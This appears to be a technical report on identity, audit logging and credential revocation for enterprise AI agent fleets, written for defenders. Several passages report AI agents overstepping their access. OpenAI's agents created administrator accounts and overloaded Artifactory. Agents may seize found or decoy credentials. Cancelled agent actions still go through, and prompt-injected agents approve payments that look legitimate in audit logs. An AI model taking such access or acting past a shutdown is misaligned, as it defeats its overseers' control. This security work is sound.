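An agent should be registered before it receives any credential. In Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, an agent enters production through a registry entry that names its purpose, owner, permitted tools and risk tier, and a person decides whether to admit it. Attestation gives the running program its identity only after that.

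An inventory that people update separately soon goes out of date. The company can avoid this by letting only the registry create SPIRE entries, cloud trust rules and broker policies. An agent without a record then gets no credential from the company's systems. For outside services, the registry could use SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across systems. Booth and colleagues list SCIM as a candidate for agents, but it doesn't authenticate them or decide what they may do.

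If Amir moves to another department, the staff database notifies the registry, which passes the billing agent to Amir's manager. The manager has two weeks to accept it, name another owner or let it expire. The manager should review the agent's permissions and recent activity before accepting, because naming an owner does little good if that person doesn't know what the agent does. The owner should also have to approve the record again when the agent gets a new tool or model.

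To retire the billing agent, the company stops the orchestrator from starting new copies and lets the current tasks finish. It then removes the SPIRE entry, trust rules, broker policy and any static keys, and checks the logs for further use. It keeps the agent's record and never gives the name to another agent, because old log entries would then appear to describe the new agent.

Leaked keys keep working for years because leaving them alone is the easiest choice. The end date addresses this by retiring the billing agent if nobody acts. But it could also stop customer support on 31 March because Amir ignored an email, so the registry should send warnings weeks ahead and the company should be able to restore the agent quickly.

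### Orphaned and unregistered agents

An orphaned agent still runs, or still has working credentials, but nobody is responsible for it. Its owner may have left, or a pilot project may have ended without anyone removing its service account. A sub-agent can also keep running after its parent has stopped. Orphaned agents are useful to attackers because nobody is watching them. NIST also warns that an agent trying to reach its goal may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access.

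Unregistered agents mostly come from people who want to get work done. A developer runs a coding agent on a laptop under their own account, or a sales manager connects an outside assistant to the company's email by clicking "allow". NIST notes that agents on local machines make a central list hard to keep, because they use the user's identity and often store static keys in local files. The registry can't block such an agent by refusing it a credential, because the agent already has its user's credential.

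The company can find both idle and unregistered agents by comparing the registry with accounts in its cloud services, applications that employees have connected, tokens its issuers have signed and bills from model providers. If a record shows no recent activity, it may belong to an agent that the company should retire. Activity that matches no record points to an unregistered agent or a more serious problem. For example, the administrator accounts that OpenAI's agents created in Artifactory would have had no matching request from a person.

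A coding agent that uses its developer's login would still be hard to spot, because its activity matches a real employee's record. The model provider's bill might reveal it if the company pays, but many employees pay for their own subscriptions.

*Agent Identity Registry* (2026), an individual Internet-Draft, proposes a public registry for agents from many organisations. Competing registrars would enrol the agents, giving the highest trust tier to those backed by security hardware and a lower one to those that exist only as software. The registry could help a supplier look up a stranger's agent, but it wouldn't help the company find its own unregistered agents, since their users would be unlikely to enrol them there either.

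### What one log entry has to contain

Suppose a support employee named Lee asks for a refund of the customer's second March payment. The orchestrator starts a billing agent, which confirms the double payment and starts a refund agent. The refund agent asks the credential broker to send the refund to the outside payment processor. The broker's log entry might look like this:

```
{
  "time": "2026-04-02T10:14:07Z",
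  "task": "task-5520",
  "requested_by": "lee@example.com",
  "agent": "refund-agent",
  "instance": "refund-agent-0088",
  "parent": "billing-agent-0417",
  "grant": "refund-policy-12, token hash 9c41...",
  "action": "refund 40.00 USD",
  "resource": "payment-7731",
  "input": "complaint-2209",
  "decision": "allowed",
  "result": "completed, processor reference R-60415"
}
```

Each audit entry records who made the request, which agent acted, under which grant and with what result. The decision and the result need separate fields because the broker can allow a refund that the processor then rejects. If the log recorded only "allowed", an investigator might count money that never left the account.

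The input field points to the complaint that the billing agent read. Booth and colleagues include this kind of tracking of prompts and data sources among the areas their project may explore. The tracking helps with prompt injection, where every other field can look normal. Enterprise Security Tech describes compromised agents that approve payments or change contracts while appearing legitimate in audit logs. An investigator who can open the complaint may find the hostile instruction in it.

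### Where a shared account loses the trail

Now suppose that all the agents use one service account, called `agent-service`.

| Hop | Log with separate identities | Log with a shared account |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator starts the billing agent | Lee asked; orchestrator 2 started billing agent 417 | Lee asked; `agent-service` started a program |
| Billing agent starts the refund agent | Billing agent 417 passed on Lee's authority to refund $40 | `agent-service` requested a token |
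| Refund agent sends the refund through the broker | Refund agent 88 refunded $40 for Lee | `agent-service` refunded $40 |

Lee's name disappears from the logs at the second hop because the new token identifies only the service account. From that point, it is also impossible to tell from the logs which agent acted. If each agent had its own identity, the nested `act` claim in the token would preserve both Lee's identity and the agent's.

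An investigator could try to match the entries by time. If the fleet sends 100 requests a second and the two systems' clocks may differ by up to two seconds in either direction, about 400 requests could match. The amount would probably identify a $40 refund. But if an agent had copied customer records instead, its requests would look the same as hundreds of ordinary reads.

The payment processor can't tell which of the company's agents issued a refund, even if each has its own identity inside the company, because the processor sees only the company's API key. The broker can put the task number in the refund's reference field, which most payment systems offer, so that both companies have it on record. If the processor later questions a refund, the company can use the number to find the agent and the employee behind it.

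When an agent uses a user's account, the log names the user instead of the agent. NIST says this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to show later that a particular party took an action. The company might blame an employee for a refund the agent issued, and an employee who issued a fraudulent refund could blame the agent.

Approvals need careful records too. A log entry reading "Lee approved" shows only that Lee clicked a button, perhaps by reflex. SpruceID, which sells digital identity software, told NIST that a request for extra permission should be understandable out of context, so that someone can review it later. The company running the agents should therefore store the exact text Lee saw and how long Lee took to answer.

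### Making changes to the log detectable

Anyone who can edit the log can remove their own actions from it. A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent this, but it makes the change detectable. The simplest kind links each entry to the one before with a hash:

```
hash 1 = H(entry 1)
hash 2 = H(hash 1 + entry 2)
hash 3 = H(hash 2 + entry 3)
```

If somebody alters entry 2, hash 2 no longer matches, and neither does any later hash. An attacker with full control of the logging system could recalculate them all, so the company has to regularly send the latest hash to a system that the attacker can't change. If it does this every minute, the attacker can rewrite only the last minute or so without leaving evidence. Amazon's CloudTrail, which records activity in AWS accounts, has a similar optional feature that produces a signed file of hashes every hour, with a reference to the previous hour's file.

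A plain chain is slow to check, because confirming one old entry can mean recalculating everything after it. A Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash remains. If each of the day's 576,000 agents made ten logged requests, the log would have 5.76 million entries, and an auditor could confirm any one of them against the final hash using 23 other hashes. The company could show the processor that the refund entry is genuine without revealing the rest of the log.

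Neither method ensures that an entry is true. If the refund agent writes its own log, it can record a $40 refund after sending $400, and the chain will preserve the false entry. The broker or the payment processor should write the entry instead. The log should also be kept outside the systems it describes. When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, it erased the agents' message board, which was a hazard but also contained evidence.

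Booth and colleagues ask how agents could log both their actions and their intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner". Actions are easier to log than intent. To record intent, the company can store the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did, and the investigators there found it very useful. But a hash can only show that the stored text hasn't changed since, not that it explains why the model acted.

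Permanent logs also conflict with the duty to delete personal data. One solution is to keep the customer's details in a separate store and put only a hash of them, mixed with a random value, in the chain. The company can later delete both the details and the random value, and the chain will still verify.

### What cryptographic proof of authorisation adds and costs

Anyone reading a log entry marked "allowed" has to trust the system that wrote it. The broker could sign each decision, which adds little overhead and shows that the decision came from the broker, but not that the broker applied the policy correctly.

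Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, propose attaching a mathematical proof that a particular request satisfied a particular policy. They use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the private facts behind it. For Lee's refund, it would work roughly like this:

1. The company turns its refund policy into a set of equations and runs a one-time setup that produces a key for creating proofs and a key for checking them.
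2. The refund agent combines its secret, the refund details and private facts, such as its risk rating, and creates a proof.
3. It sends the proof to a gateway with a public statement, which contains its identifier, hashes of the request and its context, the policy version, a single-use number and the time.
4. The gateway checks the proof, confirms that nobody has used the number before, and allows or refuses the request.

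The agent couldn't reuse the proof for another refund, and another agent couldn't present it as its own. The payment processor could also check that the refund met the company's policy without seeing the customer's file. Such a proof would be most useful between organisations that don't trust each other's logs. Inside the invented company, where the same people run the broker and read its log, a signed decision is probably enough.

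This approach has considerable drawbacks. Somebody has to express the policy as equations, and a mistake would produce valid proofs of the wrong rule. Every program must also write the same request in exactly the same form, or the hashes won't match. The prototype's proof system, Groth16, has short proofs that take constant time to check, but it needs a setup that everyone has to trust, and it wouldn't resist a quantum computer. The gateway must also keep a record of used numbers, and an attacker who took over the gateway could allow old proofs to be reused.

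The work is at an early stage. The prototype's public statement covers the agent, a hash of its plan, the single-use number and the time, but not the context and policy version that the full design requires. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández call their security arguments informal sketches and leave complete proofs to later work.

They also say that a valid proof doesn't establish what happened next. The agent could prove that a $40 refund was allowed and then send a different request. Something trusted, such as protected hardware or a signed receipt, therefore has to check or record the action when it takes place. At the invented company, the broker could compare the request it is about to send with the hash in the proof, but the company would then be trusting the broker again.

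### Detecting misuse

A complete log is useful after an incident and can also reveal one in progress, depending largely on how well the inventory describes normal behavior. Suppose SPIRE's server or the company's authorisation server receives a token request for a billing agent from a machine where the orchestrator has placed no such agent. Either the records are wrong or somebody has copied the agent or its credentials. Without the orchestrator's records, the same request would look ordinary.

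If each agent instance has its own identity, the same identity appearing on two machines is also suspicious. But the company's 300 billing agents may share a SPIFFE ID across dozens of machines every day. A certificate's private key should stay on the machine that created it, so the rule should look for the same certificate on two machines. Gateways can still cause false alarms by making one machine's traffic appear to come from another's address.

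Volume is harder to judge, because a billing agent might read three records for one complaint and 300 for another. The company can set limits for each kind of task, such as allowing access to only one customer's records per complaint, which are more informative than a single limit for the whole fleet. A thief may still stay below these limits by working slowly or spreading the requests over many agents.

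False alarms add up quickly in a large fleet. If each of the 576,000 daily instances requests one token and a rule wrongly flags one request in 1,000, the security team gets 576 false alarms a day, or one every two and a half minutes, and staff would soon stop reading them.

Decoy credentials avoid most of this problem. A decoy is a key that looks real but grants no access, so no legitimate program has a reason to use it. The company could leave one in a configuration folder, another in an old container image and a third in the build system. Any attempt to use a decoy raises an alarm, and because each decoy is different, the alarm also shows where it was stolen from.

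Some attempts will be innocent. Security scanners that test whether a leaked key works will set off the alarm, so the company should configure its own scanners to skip the decoys. The company's own agents may also set it off by trying a key they found while working on a task. A decoy is one of the few ways to catch this before the agent finds a real key. But a decoy works only when somebody tries it, so it won't detect a hijacked agent that misuses only its own permissions.

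Few detection rates for misused agent credentials have been published, but the delays are easier to estimate. In the CyberDesserts experiment, attackers tried most of the decoy AWS keys within 90 seconds of collecting them. According to Amazon's documentation, CloudTrail typically delivers its logs about five minutes after a request, though Amazon doesn't guarantee that time. An alarm that relied on those logs would sound about six and a half minutes after the keys were collected. By then, the attackers who gained administrator rights in eight minutes would have been nearly finished. An alarm built into the service that receives the decoy could sound within seconds.

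People can add far more delay than logs do. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials eight days after its first alert about administrator access to Artifactory. Staff blamed a security test, and an inventory might have helped them by showing whether that test was supposed to have administrator accounts.

### How many organisations keep these records

Surveys suggest that most organisations have not set up the basics, though vendors paid for the main ones. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, worked with Oasis Security, which sells software for managing non-human identities, to survey 383 professionals. Of these, 78% said their organisations had no formal policy for creating or removing agent identities. The sample is small, and the result doesn't show what organisations do in practice, since some may remove old agents carefully without a formal policy and others may ignore the one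 they have.

Postman, which sells tools for building and testing APIs, surveyed nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives about agents. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* that a quarter of their organisations have agents calling their APIs in production. A third manage agents without any formal process, fewer than a quarter maintain an inventory of them, and only 9% have a process for retiring them.

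The 9% may make the situation look worse than it is. If it is a share of all respondents, many of their organisations have no agents in production and so nothing to retire. But even if every organisation with a retirement process runs agents, only about 36% of the organisations that run agents would have one.

About a third of the companies give every agent its own identity, but fewer keep a list of their agents. Some must therefore be issuing identities without recording them centrally, and could struggle to find them all later. Three in ten let agents log in with the same credentials as any other program.

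Among companies that call themselves "API-first", meaning that they design an API before the software around it, 43.2% let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that aren't API-first at all. The API-first companies otherwise seem better organised, as they are more likely to keep an inventory and name an owner for each agent. Pogorelec attributes the difference in sharing to the larger number of agents they run. Postman's researchers caution that the survey shows only a correlation, and that the API-first respondents include more executives and directors, who may not know what their teams do every day.

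### NIST's project on agent identity

The US government's main effort to turn these practices into guidance began with the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026. It came from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercially available products and publishes instructions for copying them. The NCCoE asked about identification, authentication, authorisation, auditing and prompt injection, and listed agents for office work, security and software development as possible test cases. It left out agents from untrusted outside sources, at least at first, because a company has more control over its own agents.

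Several of the more than 600 responses came from companies that hope to sell a solution. SpruceID (2026) wanted every agent to have a unique identifier within its operating environment, which would supply both the agent's identity and its permissions. According to *NIST and AI agents* (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026), the password manager company 1Password argued that agent identity is a set of separate problems, including enrolment and attestation. Both positions fit the companies' products, but they are also consistent with the evidence from shared accounts.

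In its August post, which drew on the comments, NIST criticised shared credentials, long-lived keys, broad access, agents that use local user accounts and too much reliance on human approval. It recommended little new technology and mainly advised comparing current practices with existing standards before adding agents, arguing that agents will make any weakness worse.

On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, which the concept paper had listed as relevant to the project. On 27 October, it followed the August post with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Galluzzo was due to present the next steps at a conference on 10 November.

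The NCCoE has also published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, according to its NIST project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term the page now uses for AI.) The NCCoE now reviews feedback continuously instead of setting deadlines. The page still lists the project as "Soliciting Comments", and the practice guide, with a working example that a company could copy, is still to come.

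## How quickly one credential can be revoked

Suppose an alarm at the invented company shows that a stranger is using the access token of billing agent 417. The security team wants to stop that token and leave the other 1,999 agents working. The exposure window, which runs from the theft until the token stops working everywhere, has three parts:

```
exposure window = time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect
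```

If the team notices the theft after 7 minutes and agrees to revoke the credential 20 minutes later, and the revocation takes another 3 minutes to reach every service, the thief has had 30 minutes to use it. Decoys and good logs help the team notice a theft sooner. How quickly the revocation reaches every service depends on how each one checks credentials.

The second part depends on people and can take longer than the other two. OpenAI's staff took eight days to order the revocation. If its systems had then needed an hour to apply it, cutting that hour to a second would have shortened the total delay by about half a percent.

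Deciding whether to revoke access is easier when each agent has its own credential. Stopping agent 417 by mistake means restarting one task and losing about five minutes of work, so the company could let software suspend a single agent without asking anyone. Suspending an agent for each of the 576 daily false alarms estimated earlier would interrupt only one task in 1,000. Some mistakes take longer to undo. Microsoft warns that when an administrator disables and then restores a user's account, its Exchange email service typically takes 35 to 40 minutes to recognise the account again.

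### Waiting for the token to expire

If a service checks only a token's signature and expiry time, revoking the token has no effect until it expires. Detecting a theft sooner doesn't shorten the thief's access, because the token works until then. If the token's lifetime is *L*, the thief can use it for at most *L*, or for *L*/2 on average if the theft is equally likely at any moment of that lifetime.

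| Token lifetime | Longest exposure | Average exposure | Chance that at least 8 minutes remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 12 hours | 6 hours | 99% |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 87% |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 0% |

The attackers in the AWS case needed eight minutes to gain administrator rights. A one-hour token would usually have given them enough time, but a five-minute token never would have.

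The averages are too low for an agent that renews its tokens early. If the agent replaces each token halfway through its lifetime *L*, as SPIRE does with certificates, the current token has between *L*/2 and *L* left when someone copies it. The average is then 3*L*/4, or 45 minutes for a one-hour token.

Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. This alternative is reasonable for five-minute tokens but not for 12-hour ones. Microsoft also found that shortening its tokens' lifetimes made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk.

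Expiry also doesn't help if the thief can renew the token. South notes that long tasks may outlast an agent's first token, so the agent needs a way to get another. This is often a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens, but it could also be the private key that identifies the agent to the issuer. A thief who has either can replace a five-minute token every five minutes, so the limits in the table no longer apply.

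The team should therefore stop renewal first and then deal with the token already in use. It should also deal separately with any other tokens the thief obtained with that token. Sender-constrained refresh tokens would help. *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes a version in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, that ties tokens to a device so that a thief can't use a stolen refresh token to get new access tokens.

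### Deleting a key

A service that accepts API keys looks each one up in its own records, so deleting the record should end access immediately. But a large cloud provider keeps copies of its records on many servers, and a deletion reaches them at different times.

Leon (2026) measured this delay for the security software company Aikido in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. In each of ten trials over two days, Leon created a Google API key, deleted it, and then sent three to five requests a second with it until all of them had failed for several minutes. The deleted keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16.

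| Credential | How long it worked after deletion |
|---|---|
| Google API key | 8 to 23 minutes |
| Newer type of Gemini API key | About 1 minute |
| Google service account key | About 5 seconds |
| AWS access key | About 4 seconds |

The AWS figure comes from earlier research by Eduard Agavriloae, who showed that an attacker could use a deleted key to create new credentials in those four seconds. The team should check for new credentials after deleting a key, even if the deletion seemed instant.

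Google told users in its console that a deleted API key could no longer make requests. It first closed Leon's report as "won't fix", then reopened it on 22 May 2026 as a top-priority bug. Google's other credentials were revoked faster, which suggests that the company could shorten the delay for API keys. Ten trials are too few to establish the longest possible delay, and Leon advises assuming that a deletion takes 30 minutes to take effect.

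Testing a deleted key once or twice can give false reassurance. In a second experiment, with machines in three regions, the one in Asia had a median success rate of 22% while deleted keys were still working somewhere. At that rate, five independent test requests would all fail about 29% of the time. Google's usage graph is more informative because it still shows successful requests under the deleted key. But it groups rejected requests from all deleted keys under one "unknown" label, so the team can't tell from the graph whether the thief is still trying the key.

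### Asking the issuer about every request

With token introspection, a service sends each token it receives to the issuer and asks whether it is still active. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) requires the issuer to run every check that applies to the token, including expiry, signature and revocation, so a revoked token fails at its next use. The issuer must also require services to authenticate before they ask, because otherwise an attacker could send it guessed tokens to find out which ones are active.

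The drawback is the load on the issuer. If each of the company's 2,000 agents makes five calls a second, and all the calls go through one gateway, the gateway has to make this many checks:

```
2,000 agents × 5 calls a second = 10,000 checks a second
```

The gateway could instead cache each answer for 30 seconds. An agent makes 150 calls in that time, and only the first needs a check:

```
2,000 agents ÷ 30 seconds ≈ 67 checks a second
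```

Caching cuts the load by a factor of 150, but a revoked token can work for up to 30 seconds longer, or 15 seconds on average. If the gateway runs on ten servers with separate caches, the load rises to as many as 667 checks a second, because each server has to check tokens separately.

Richer lets the designer choose how long to cache answers, and suggests that caching may not suit highly sensitive services. The company could check the token with the issuer on every call that makes a change, such as a refund, and use cached answers only for reads. If one call in 100 makes a change, the total would be about 167 checks a second, and no one could use a stolen token to issue a refund after it was revoked.

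### Publishing a status list

A service can also download the status of many tokens at once. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines a format for this. The IETF has approved it and was editing it for publication in November. The issuer gives each new token a position in a row of bits, where 0 means valid and 1 means revoked, and writes that position and the list's address into the token. To revoke the token, the issuer changes its bit to 1 and publishes a new signed list. A list with more bits per token can also mark a token as suspended, which would suit agent 417 while the team investigates.

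The lists are small because they compress well. For a million tokens with 1% revoked, the compressed row of bits takes up 13.7 kilobytes, while a compressed list of the revoked tokens' identifiers would take up about 158 kilobytes.

The load on the issuer depends on how many servers download the list, not on how many calls the agents make. If 50 servers each fetch it once a minute, the issuer answers less than one request a second.

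The delay depends on when each server fetches a new list. Suppose the issuer publishes one every minute. A server that fetches a list 59 seconds after publication and keeps it for a full minute won't fetch another until almost two minutes after the first came out. A token revoked just after the first list came out could keep working there for almost two minutes. If servers instead count the minute from publication, the delay is at most slightly over a minute. Looker and colleagues recommend counting from the fetch because it spreads out the downloads, but they suggest counting from publication for critical uses.

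### Sending revocation events

An issuer can also notify services as soon as it revokes a credential. The Shared Signals Framework carries these messages, and OpenID's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events they can report, such as the end of a session. Kasselman and colleagues say that a recipient may respond to a warning by reducing an agent's privileges instead of cutting it off. They require services to enforce a revocation "without undue delay" but don't set a maximum time.

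The best-documented example is Microsoft's continuous access evaluation, which is based on CAEP and has been generally available since January 2022, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). When an administrator revokes a user's sessions, Entra ID sends an event to services such as Exchange. The next time a program presents one of that user's tokens, Exchange finds the event and refuses the token, even though it hasn't expired. Exchange also tells the program to discard its saved copy and return to Entra ID, which checks the user again. An older program that can't process this reply might keep trying the same token.

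Microsoft aims to respond in near real time but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. That is still an improvement for many services. Wong (2025) explains that in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing and building code, access could previously continue for up to an hour after an administrator disabled an account. Changes to group membership can take up to a day, so if the team tried to stop an agent by removing its user from a group, the agent might keep its access until the next day.

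Support for software identities is narrower. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, only Microsoft Graph, an interface to data in Microsoft's cloud services, acts on these events for software. The developer has to opt in, and the feature doesn't cover managed identities, which Azure creates and maintains for programs. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) explains how an administrator can mark an application as compromised with one command. If the application's token lacks the claim showing support for these events, access can last for the usual 60 to 90 minutes. The administrator also needs a rule that blocks risky applications from signing in again, or a thief who can renew the token will get a new one.

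Because services can now reject a token early, Microsoft lets tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours instead of one hour. Microsoft says this makes applications more stable without weakening security. Office 365 for IT Pros questions whether the longer lifetime is wise when not every application supports the events.

Which option gives a thief less time depends on how often events fail to arrive. With one-hour tokens and no events, a thief has 30 minutes on average. With 28-hour tokens, a thief has 14 hours on average if the event never arrives. If every event that does arrive takes the full 15 minutes, the longer tokens give thieves more time on average when more than about 2% of events go missing. The invented company can both send events and keep its tokens short-lived.

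### Refusing tokens issued before a set time

AWS uses a different method for its temporary credentials. According to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, nobody can revoke these credentials, but AWS checks their permissions at every request. An administrator can therefore leave the credentials valid and remove everything they allow. The rule looks like this:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
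  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "DateLessThan": {
      "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-04-02T10:30:00Z"
    }
  }
}
```

An AWS role can have a rule that refuses every request from sessions that began before a cutoff time, such as 10:30. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that adds this rule with a cutoff about 30 seconds in the future, to cover sessions that start before the rule has reached every region. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* warns that a new policy may take a few minutes to take effect.

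The cutoff applies to everyone who uses the role. If the 300 billing agents share a role, they all lose access and have to start new sessions. AWS's command-line tool saves credentials until they expire, so agents that use it may keep failing until somebody clears the saved credentials. The company should practise the cutoff before an incident.

AWS can also deny one session without affecting the others, if the company can identify that session. The safest label is the source identity, a name attached when the session starts. Unlike an ordinary session name, it can't change afterwards, even if the session is used to take another role. If the orchestrator sets each agent's source identity to its instance number, the team can block agent 417 alone.

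A cutoff doesn't affect sessions that begin after it. A thief who still has agent 417's identity can take the role again a minute later, so the team has to block that identity as well.

Any service that checks signed tokens can use the same idea, because tokens normally include their time of issue. The customer database would store one cutoff time for each kind of agent and refuse tokens issued before it. Signature-only tokens could then be revoked with little overhead, and the database wouldn't need to contact the issuer on every request.

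### Blocking the agent at a gateway

If agent 417's requests pass through a gateway or credential broker, the team can block the agent there. Once every copy of the gateway has the new rule, the agent's next request fails. This works even when the outside service accepts only a static API key.

The block does not stop requests that bypass the gateway. Someone who steals a bearer token for cloud storage can send it directly to the cloud provider. A rule that accepts the token only from the company's network addresses would prevent this, even before anyone noticed the theft. Microsoft says its services enforce such location rules instantly, although it makes exceptions for some complicated networks unless the administrator chooses a stricter setting.

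Work already in progress may continue after any kind of revocation. PostgreSQL checks a login when a connection opens, so agent 417's connection can stay open after its token stops working, until an administrator closes it. A refund may also be waiting in a queue, already marked as approved. Shajari's proposed gateway detects such outdated approvals by a version number that increases whenever an agent's authority changes. The company could number its refund approvals the same way, as long as it checks the number immediately before sending the money.

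| Method | Delay | Load with 2,000 agents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the key | 4 seconds to 23 minutes in tests | None per request | Some servers accept the key after others refuse it |
| Wait for expiry | Up to the token's lifetime | More renewals if tokens are short | No help if the thief can renew |
| Ask the issuer | Next request, or up to 30 seconds with a cache | 10,000 checks a second, or 67 with a cache | Every service depends on the issuer |
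| Publish a status list | Up to two minutes with a one-minute list | Under one download a second for 50 servers | Services may rely on an old list |
| Send an event | Near real time, up to 15 minutes at Microsoft | One message per revocation to each service | A lost event looks like no event |
| Set an issue-time cutoff | Up to a few minutes at AWS | One rule per role | Interrupts every agent that shares the role |
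| Block at a gateway | Next request once all copies have the rule | One rule per agent | Doesn't affect requests that bypass the gateway |

For the invented company, five-minute tokens and a block at the broker would handle most credential thefts from a single agent. Refunds justify checking with the issuer each time. The issue-time cutoff is the best fallback for cloud roles, whose sessions last at least 15 minutes.

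### The experience of web certificates

Browsers faced the same problem with the certificates that identify websites. These used to last for years. An issuer could revoke one early if somebody stole its private key, but browsers then needed a way to find out. Looker and colleagues summarise the drawbacks of each method. Full lists of revoked certificates didn't scale well. Asking the issuer about a single certificate revealed which site a person was visiting. Letting the website supply a recent answer from the issuer avoided some of these problems, but the answer was less up to date.

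When an issuer didn't reply to a revocation check, browsers generally accepted the certificate, because refusing it would have made every site that used that issuer unreachable during an outage. But an attacker who could impersonate a website often also controlled the victim's network connection and could block the check, so it tended to fail when it was needed. Google's Chrome stopped making routine online checks in 2012 and relied instead on a short list of important revocations that Google sent to the browser.

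The industry then turned to shorter certificate lifetimes. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit issuer, shut down its online checking service in 2025 and now offers certificates that last about six days. Browser makers and issuers have agreed to reduce the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47 by March 2029.

This history supports short lifetimes for agents' tokens, though 47 days would be far too long. It is weaker evidence against revocation checks inside a company. Browser makers didn't control the thousands of networks and many independent issuers involved, but the invented company runs both its issuer and its database, so it can require the database to check for revocation.

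### When the revocation service is unreachable

The company still has to decide what the database does when it can't reach the issuer. The database can refuse requests (failing closed) or accept any token that otherwise looks valid (failing open). At 10,000 calls a second, failing closed during a ten-minute outage would block six million calls and shut down customer support. Failing open would let a revoked token keep working until it expired or the issuer came back.

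The risk of failing open depends on whether outages and thefts are related. If they are unrelated, the risk looks small. Suppose the issuer is unreachable 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes a month, and the company revokes ten credentials a month. A revocation would then fall during an outage about once every eight years. But an attacker might cause an outage deliberately by flooding the issuer with requests. A group of agents could also take the issuer down by accident, as OpenAI's agents took down Artifactory with their traffic.

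Short tokens limit the risk of failing open (accepting tokens when revocation can't be checked), because a stolen five-minute token soon expires. But if the service that is down also signs new tokens, agents with five-minute tokens will soon stop anyway because they can't renew them, as would happen if SPIRE's server failed. Microsoft's 28-hour tokens make such a stoppage less likely, and Microsoft counts the less frequent renewals as a gain in resilience.

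As a compromise, the issuer of a status list can tell services to check for a new list every minute but let them use the old one for, say, 15 minutes if no new list is available. Looker and colleagues forbid services to rely on the old list after that. Pushed events fail open by default, because a service that receives no event continues to treat the credential as valid. A test event every minute would let the service detect a broken connection.

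The choice doesn't have to be the same for every action. The customer database could allow reads of a single customer's records for five minutes without a check, while the broker refuses all refunds until the issuer is back. A delayed refund is an inconvenience, but the company may never recover money sent to a thief. The company should also disconnect the issuer in a test system and watch what each service does, because a service's default settings may already determine whether it allows or refuses requests.

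## Shutting off a whole fleet, with its copies and sub-agents

Suppose the security team has revoked billing agent 417's access token, and every service now refuses it. The agent may have left other things behind that still work.

| What agent 417 may have left | Why it still works |
|---|---|
| A second token or key | It has its own expiry time and its own record at the issuer |
| A sub-agent | It has its own credential and runs as a separate process |
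| A queued refund or scheduled job | The queue accepted it earlier and may not check the token again |
| An account it created | Nothing links the account to agent 417's token |
| A copy, or a version restored from a backup | It may hold the same private key, or start again with its old limits |

*Optional Traps* (2026) describes a test in which a group of agents, each with its own signed identity, attacked a gateway. Three of them tried a decoy key. The gateway immediately revoked each of the three and refused their 58 later requests, but the other attackers kept their access. In another run, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key used the decoy instead and lost its access.

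### Work that continues after the token stops

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that none fully prevented actions from going through after someone paused or cancelled a run, or after it timed out.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains how an agent's action can still go through after a team has made every usual check. In the billing case, agent 417 puts a refund in a queue and reserves the money. The team then cancels the task, gets a confirmation, revokes the token, and sees the agent's process exit. But the refund is still in the queue, and another program can send it.

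Their solution starts from the root of the delegation tree, which is the original grant of authority that all the later work depends on. They call a root quiescent when no service can accept another action under it and the records account for everything that services accepted before the shutdown. Suppose the root is the support team's permission to issue refunds, and the current version is number 7. The shutdown would work like this:

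1. A central ledger records that version 7 has ended. From then on, the issuer refuses to create or pass on any authority under it.
2. Each service sets up a fence, a rule that rejects every later request relying on version 7.
3. Each service lists what version 7 left there, such as tasks, queued messages, timers and credentials. It closes each item, shows that it accepted the item before the fence, or moves it to another valid grant.
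4. A checker matches every message that one service sent to another with a record of its arrival, rejection or expiry.
5. The checker reports that the root is quiescent, that it isn't, or that the evidence is incomplete. A timeout never counts as success.

Step 3 protects shared work. A translation agent may be working for both the support team and the sales team. It can continue a job under the sales team's grant only if that grant is sufficient by itself and the ledger records the switch. A job that needed both grants has to stop.

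Zhu and Wang tested a program that confirmed a cancellation and then attempted the cancelled action. With cancellation alone, the action went through in both trials. It also went through when they ended the root without setting up a fence. When they ended the root and set up a fence, the service rejected the action, even after a restart. All 17 test cases gave the expected result, but they ran on a local prototype that contacted no outside service.

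The invented company's payment processor probably offers no such fence. The company could put one in its credential broker, provided every refund has to pass through the broker. A refund the processor has already accepted would still go ahead, and the company would have to recover the money separately.

### Withdrawing one delegation

Sometimes a company wants to end one working relationship between agents without stopping all the agents involved. Suppose a refund orchestrator and a fraud-review orchestrator both use the same document agent, which in turn uses a translation agent. If the team withdraws the refund orchestrator's delegation, the document agent should keep working because the fraud-review orchestrator still authorises it.

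Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat the delegations as a graph *G*, in which each delegation is an edge *e*. The agents that should lose their authority are:

```
reach(G) − reach(G without e)
```

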